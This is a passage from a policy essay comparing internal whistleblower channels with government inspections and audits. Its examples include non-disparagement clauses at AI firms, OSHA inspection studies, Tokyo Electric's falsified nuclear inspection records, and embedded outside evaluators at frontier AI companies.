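In 2024, employees leaving OpenAI put their shares at risk if they didn't sign its exit terms. LawAI describes the effect of these terms as a lifelong ban on criticism of the company, even criticism based on publicly known facts. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

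Kokotajlo's choice was unusual. Even someone who thinks a court would probably refuse to enforce such an agreement may not want to risk $2 million. With a 10% chance of losing the shares, the expected cost of speaking is $200,000, plus any legal fees. The agreement can therefore keep people silent without the company going to court, and no one can count how many people sign it.

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in November 2026. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that some employees in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave. It cites a Washington Post report based on one of the contracts and interviews with two current workers. Google says it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires. The workers want it to delete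 the clause from existing contracts as well.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One told the Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That is one anonymous employee's view of Google's motive, and old wording can stay in a contract because nobody got round to changing it. But if Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it, whereas a promise not to enforce it depends on whoever is in charge later.

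The clause probably can't stop a worker from reporting a danger to someone's health or safety. British law voids any part of a contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, and such a report can qualify as one. But general criticism doesn't qualify, and the conditions for going to the press are strict. A researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast but can't point to a specific danger may have no protection. SB 53's ban on silencing contracts has a similar limit, since it protects only certain reports.

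Companies can also use contracts to keep disputes out of court. An arbitration clause signed on the first day at work sends any later claim to a private hearing, which other employees may never hear about. Sayidali and colleagues welcome the proposed ban on such clauses for retaliation claims in the federal AI whistleblower bills.

### Trade secrets and security

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee and have them bring the rival's model weights. Firms would then have less reason to invest in research. A public warning could also help someone misuse a model, for example if the tester in the nerve agent case published the full results.

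These are good reasons to limit what people can reveal and to whom, but they don't justify a ban on criticism. Someone can say that a company released a model too early without revealing the model's weights or how it was trained.

Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester could therefore send the nerve agent results to California's attorney general to show that the company had lied about them, but the immunity would not cover giving the same file to a journalist or an outside safety group.

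The federal immunity requires a suspected violation, a gap it shares with many older whistleblower laws. If the company hasn't lied or broken any rules, SB 53 may still forbid it to punish the tester for reporting the danger to the attorney general, but it is less clear that the federal immunity would stop the company from suing over the secrets in the report. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious dangers. The same officials would receive these reports, so the secrets would be no more exposed than they are now.

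An internal report avoids most of this trouble. The tester can attach the complete results without sending them outside the company, and the investigator may already have permission to read them. For a company worried about leaks, this is probably the best reason to run a channel that people trust, since an employee who gives up on it will have to take the evidence elsewhere.

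## How does a channel duty compare with government inspection?

The evidence for government inspection is stronger than the evidence for internal channels, largely because some agencies choose at random which workplaces to inspect. Inspectors normally go where people have been hurt, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year often improves the next year even without an inspection. Random selection helps researchers separate that improvement from the effect of inspection.

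*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

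*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found an effect of the same size in a federal programme that assigned some OSHA inspections at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The average workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection, so these were fairly dangerous places. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected an inspection to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

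Extra inspections don't always achieve much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better with pollution rules. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these chosen visits cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

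The two countries' results may differ because the plants in Gujarat were already getting visits, and a second visit in a year probably changes less than the first one in a decade. Another possible reason is that employers pay part of the cost of an injury, whereas a plant may save money by polluting a river. But the studies agree that where inspectors go matters a great deal, and staff reports could help inspectors decide.

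The studies measure injuries and pollution, which are common enough to count. They don't show how often inspectors find deliberately hidden dangers, and explosions may not fall by the same 9% as injuries.

### How often inspectors come

In the 2025 financial year, the United States had 618 federal and 1,033 state workplace safety inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to figures from the union federation AFL-CIO in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace they cover once, up from 84 years in 1991. If OSHA spread its visits evenly, somebody who worked at one site for 40 years would have about a one in five chance of seeing a federal inspector there.

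A refinery can expect more OSHA visits than a bookshop, and some industries are supervised much more closely. US law requires the government to inspect each mine several times a year, though the AFL-CIO says the mine safety agency has too few inspectors to do so, Common Dreams reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Millstone had them too, so an inspector's presence doesn't guarantee that workers feel able to speak up.

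Even when inspectors visit a site, they see only a small part of it. Suppose the invented chemical plant has 2,000 test certificates, one of them false, and an inspector reads 50 at random. The inspector has a 2.5% chance of reading the false one, and even then might not spot it, because it looks like the others.

Firms may also know when an inspector is coming. American law generally forbids warning an employer about an OSHA visit, but some checks have to follow a schedule. Inspectors can look inside a reactor only when it is shut down, for example, so the operator knows roughly when they will arrive and has time to prepare.

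### Tokyo Electric

Japan's largest electricity company, Tokyo Electric, hid damage to its nuclear reactors from the government for years. Some of the damage was to core shrouds, the steel cylinders around the reactor core. A subsidiary of the American company General Electric inspected the reactors for Tokyo Electric, so some people outside the utility knew the results.

On 3 July 2000 an employee of the subsidiary wrote to the regulator, giving a real name and address, and reported that Tokyo Electric had falsified records about cracks at its Fukushima No. 1 plant. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an article in an anti-nuclear group's newsletter, says the informant also described edited video that concealed a repair. Japan had recently passed a law to protect people who reported misconduct at nuclear plants to the regulator, and officials said this was the first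 such letter, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Japan Times (2002) relied on unnamed sources for much of its account of what happened after the letter.

The regulator had an informant with direct knowledge, a named plant and a specific accusation. It then took more than two years to make the case public:

- On 4 July 2000 it told Tokyo Electric to check for irregular reports. The company answered later that day that it could not confirm the problems.
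- In September 2000 it inspected the reactor and did not find them.
- On 25 December 2000 it told the company to look again, and sent documents that included the informant's name and signature.
- In May 2002 Tokyo Electric and the General Electric subsidiary set up a joint team to investigate.
- On 29 August 2002 the regulator announced that Tokyo Electric had falsified inspection records, and the company admitted it.

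The first inspection may have failed because there was little left to find. According to sources cited by Modern Power Systems, Tokyo Electric had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment named in the letter. The regulator stayed in contact with the informant, who gave it another lead.

Officials later said they had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure whether they had the power to investigate. Their uncertainty about their powers is plausible, since most of the false records came from inspections the companies carried out voluntarily. Their claim about protecting the informant is hard to believe, because the regulator had given the informant's name to Tokyo Electric within six months of the letter.

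The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reported that Tokyo Electric's president, Nobuya Minami, had announced he would resign along with several other executives, and that five reactors were to shut for government inspection. In its preliminary findings, the regulator thought that six of the 29 suspected false reports might involve failures to meet technical requirements, five involved neglect or falsification of inspection results, and four showed a poor attitude to safety. It found no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to differences of technical opinion between Tokyo Electric and General Electric. It said the cracks posed no immediate danger, but Nuke Info Tokyo objects that this judgment relied on Tokyo Electric's own calculations.

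A month later, a worse deception came out. Tokyo Electric had pumped compressed air into the building around one reactor during a periodic inspection so that it would pass a leak test. The government shut that reactor for a year. Dawn reports that in 2007 the company admitted falsifying technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002 to get through compulsory government inspections more easily.

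Inspections without inside information failed at Tokyo Electric for 25 years, partly because the company tailored its data to them. The informant's letter also achieved little on its own. The regulator asked the company whether the accusation was true and gave it about two months' warning before sending inspectors. The truth came out only after officials had inside information and were willing to press the company for answers.

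A duty to run an internal channel might not have helped much at Tokyo Electric. The informant worked for a contractor, General Electric, so Tokyo Electric's channel would have had to accept reports from outside its own workforce. General Electric might not have wanted to accuse its customer, and it suspended four of its own employees over the affair. The falsification also let Tokyo Electric keep its reactors running, so an internal report would have needed to reach someone prepared to shut them down.

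### The two tools compared

| | Internal channel | Government inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reveal | Anything a worker knows, including lies in the records | Whatever is visible during the visit or in the documents, including faults that staff have stopped noticing |
| Timing | Any day, perhaps hours after someone spots the danger | Some days only, often years apart |
| Who pays | The firm | Mostly taxpayers or licence holders, though the firm loses some time |
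| Independence | Weak, unless the investigator answers to someone outside management | Stronger, though officials can grow too close to the firms they inspect |
| Value as evidence | One person's account, until somebody checks it | An official finding that can support a penalty |
| Who bears the risk | The worker who reports | No individual worker, if the visit is routine |
| How a firm can evade it | Frighten staff, ignore reports or run the channel for show | Prepare for the visit, falsify records or repair the evidence |

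When a government relies on workers' reports instead of inspections, it saves money partly by asking workers to risk their jobs. A routine inspection doesn't need an accuser, so the employer has nobody to punish afterwards.

Inspectors also have an advantage when nobody inside the firm realises that something is wrong. Staff who have worked beside a corroded pipe for ten years may think it is normal, but an inspector who saw the same kind of pipe burst at another plant will see it as a hazard.

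### The chance of catching one false certificate

The two tools can cover for each other's failures, but less well than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose a plant has one false certificate and, generously, that inspectors visit every year. They have a 20% chance of catching it on each visit. There is also a 50% chance each year that somebody reports it through the internal channel and the firm acts. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

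If the two are independent, the chance that both miss the certificate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 60%.

Suppose the manager has forced out an engineer for speaking up. The other workers become afraid to report problems, and the chance of a successful staff report falls to 5%. If the inspectors' chance stays at 20%, the combined chance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.95), or 24%. But frightened workers also tell inspectors less. An inspector who asks where the test pump was that week may get no answer. If this halves the inspectors' chance to 10%, the combined chance falls to 14.5%.

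| | Inspection alone | Staff reports alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff feel free to speak | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Fear silences the channel | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Fear also silences staff when inspectors visit | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

If the government stops inspecting and relies on the channel, the chance of catching the certificate falls from 60% to 50% at the plant where people speak freely. The money saved may seem to justify that drop. At the plant where fear has stopped reports only through the channel, the chance falls from 24% to 5%. Inspection adds most at the plants where the channel doesn't work, and the government may not know which plants those are.

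A false certificate that fools an inspector this year will probably fool the same inspector next year. Tokyo Electric's falsifications went on for 25 years. If each annual inspection had an independent 20% chance of catching the certificate, the chance over five years would be 67%, but because the visits aren't really independent, the actual chance is probably lower.

### Letting reports direct the inspectors

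A regulator can also use staff reports to decide where to send its inspectors, but only external reports or internal ones that it has a right to see.

Even an unreliable report can help a regulator choose which plants to inspect. Suppose 2% of plants have a false test certificate, and only 10% of the complaints that a regulator receives about certificates are correct. Nine out of ten visits prompted by these complaints will find no false certificate, and the firms will probably object to the wasted time. But a plant visited because of a complaint is still five times as likely to have a false certificate as one chosen at random.

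An inspector who has heard about the test pump also knows to ask for its repair slip, and might catch the lie nine times out of ten instead of one time in five.

Some evidence suggests that this works. In the study of US states that restricted non-disclosure agreements, whistleblowers prompted more inspections, and injuries fell at the workplaces that inspectors visited. The Gujarat study found that targeted visits achieved much more than random ones, though the regulator chose its targets using its own information, which may not have included reports from staff.

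The main limitation is that a complaint doesn't always lead to a visit. Federal OSHA inspected the workplace after 40% of formal complaints, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals. If the engineer in the example had the same odds, and a visiting inspector would catch the lie 90% of the time, the complaint would have a 36% chance of exposing the lie. That is better than the 20% chance with a routine yearly visit, but it may not be enough to persuade someone to risk their job by complaining.

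When OSHA doesn't visit, it may instead ask the employer to look into the problem. This is sensible for a blocked fire exit, which the employer can clear the same afternoon, but not for a false certificate, because it would warn the person who signed it. The Japanese regulator made this mistake with Tokyo Electric.

A visit can also reveal who made the report if the inspector walks straight to one vessel. Checking a dozen would be safer, though it takes longer.

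Regulators can't rely on complaints alone to decide where to inspect, because workers at a plant where everybody is afraid won't make any. They need to keep some inspections for workplaces they have heard nothing from, even though those visits will usually find less.

### Outside checks on AI companies

No US law requires AI developers to host anything like a nuclear plant's resident inspectors, though some companies have recently begun to let in outside evaluators voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to have an internal channel but doesn't require an outside check of their safety work. Illinois requires both a channel and a yearly audit by an independent third party.

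Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the Illinois audits cover developers' safety practices. The audits therefore mostly check procedure. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, and perhaps whether its internal channel works, but will find it harder to judge whether the tests were any good or whether somebody left out an alarming result. An audit may also come too late. If the safety tester from the nerve agent example finds the danger in January and the audit takes place in October, the model will have been on sale for months by then.

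The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give auditors a harder job. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private organisations to audit large frontier developers. The auditors would check both whether a developer follows its published safety framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. They would report to the Center and could refer violations to the attorney general.

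Developers would have to hire one of these organisations themselves, which creates a familiar conflict of interest, since an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The Center could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence, but only if it detected the failure. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Auditors might not take on the work without this protection, because one catastrophe could cause losses far greater than they could pay, but it also gives them less to lose if they miss a danger.

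### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law under which outside evaluators would work inside every frontier AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

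The case for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that some dangers come and go before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models and wants to do this work, adds that many risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check those controls.

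Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators and has since started. Under its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

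METR's first reports show both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is encouraging that an evaluator could publish this about its host. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's work, and in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that the company had made cuts, and could state its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

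The overseers at Millstone had a stronger position because they reported to the company and the regulator at the same time. An AI evaluator could similarly send the full report to a government office and publish a shorter one. Amodei proposes that companies share sensitive details of their risk assessments with evaluators, regulators or both.

Money is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a broader interest in the industry's growth.

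OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. No law obliges OpenAI to keep that promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

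Some critics doubt that the companies should design these checks at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning the race that he wants to slow. Amodei agrees at least that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public. His argument isn't wrong just because Anthropic might well gain from rules that bind its rivals.

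Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. An evaluator can read thousands of documents and still not know which one matters, like the inspector with 2,000 certificates. A worried employee could point it out in conversation. But SB 53 doesn't name private evaluators among the people an employee can safely report to. OpenAI's former contact with METR says he lost that job in a dispute over what he was allowed to tell METR, and employees at other companies will have noticed. A law that requires embedded evaluators should probably also protect the people who speak to them.

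### Supplement or substitute?

A channel duty is attractive to a government that is short of money, because the firm pays for the channel and the government doesn't have to hire anyone. Firms may also prefer it to inspection, since they learn about problems first and can decide what to do about them. Both therefore have a reason to treat the channel as a replacement for inspectors.

It is hard to prove that internal channels have reduced government inspection. A company that wants to keep inspectors out is unlikely to give its hotline as the reason, and the fall in OSHA's inspector numbers has more to do with budgets than with hotlines. But some rules do let firms use a channel to avoid or reduce penalties. In China, an official said that firms should not be fined for hazards that staff had already reported internally. US sentencing guidelines let companies with an effective compliance programme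 ask for a smaller fine. These arrangements can encourage firms to listen to staff, but they also give firms a reason to pay for a channel that exists mainly on paper.

A channel is more likely to supplement inspection if inspectors can see what comes through it. An Illinois auditor could ask for the anonymous reports that a developer received during the year, choose several, and find out what the company did about each one. The auditor would then have the tester's own account of the nerve agent result and wouldn't need to find the right file by chance. The company would also have a reason to act on a report when it arrived, because it would know that an auditor might read it later.

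The federal draft may have the opposite effect, replacing channels with auditors. Its summary lists licensed audits and a ban on retaliation, but no duty to run an internal channel. The draft would also override for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, probably including the channel duties in California, Illinois and Connecticut. General state whistleblower laws should survive, because the draft does not override laws of general application.

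A safety tester in California might lose some protection from retaliation as well as the channel. The federal ban on retaliation would cover reports that a company had violated federal AI law, while SB 53 also covers reports of a serious danger that breaks no law. A tester who finds such a danger in January may not be able to wait for the auditor.
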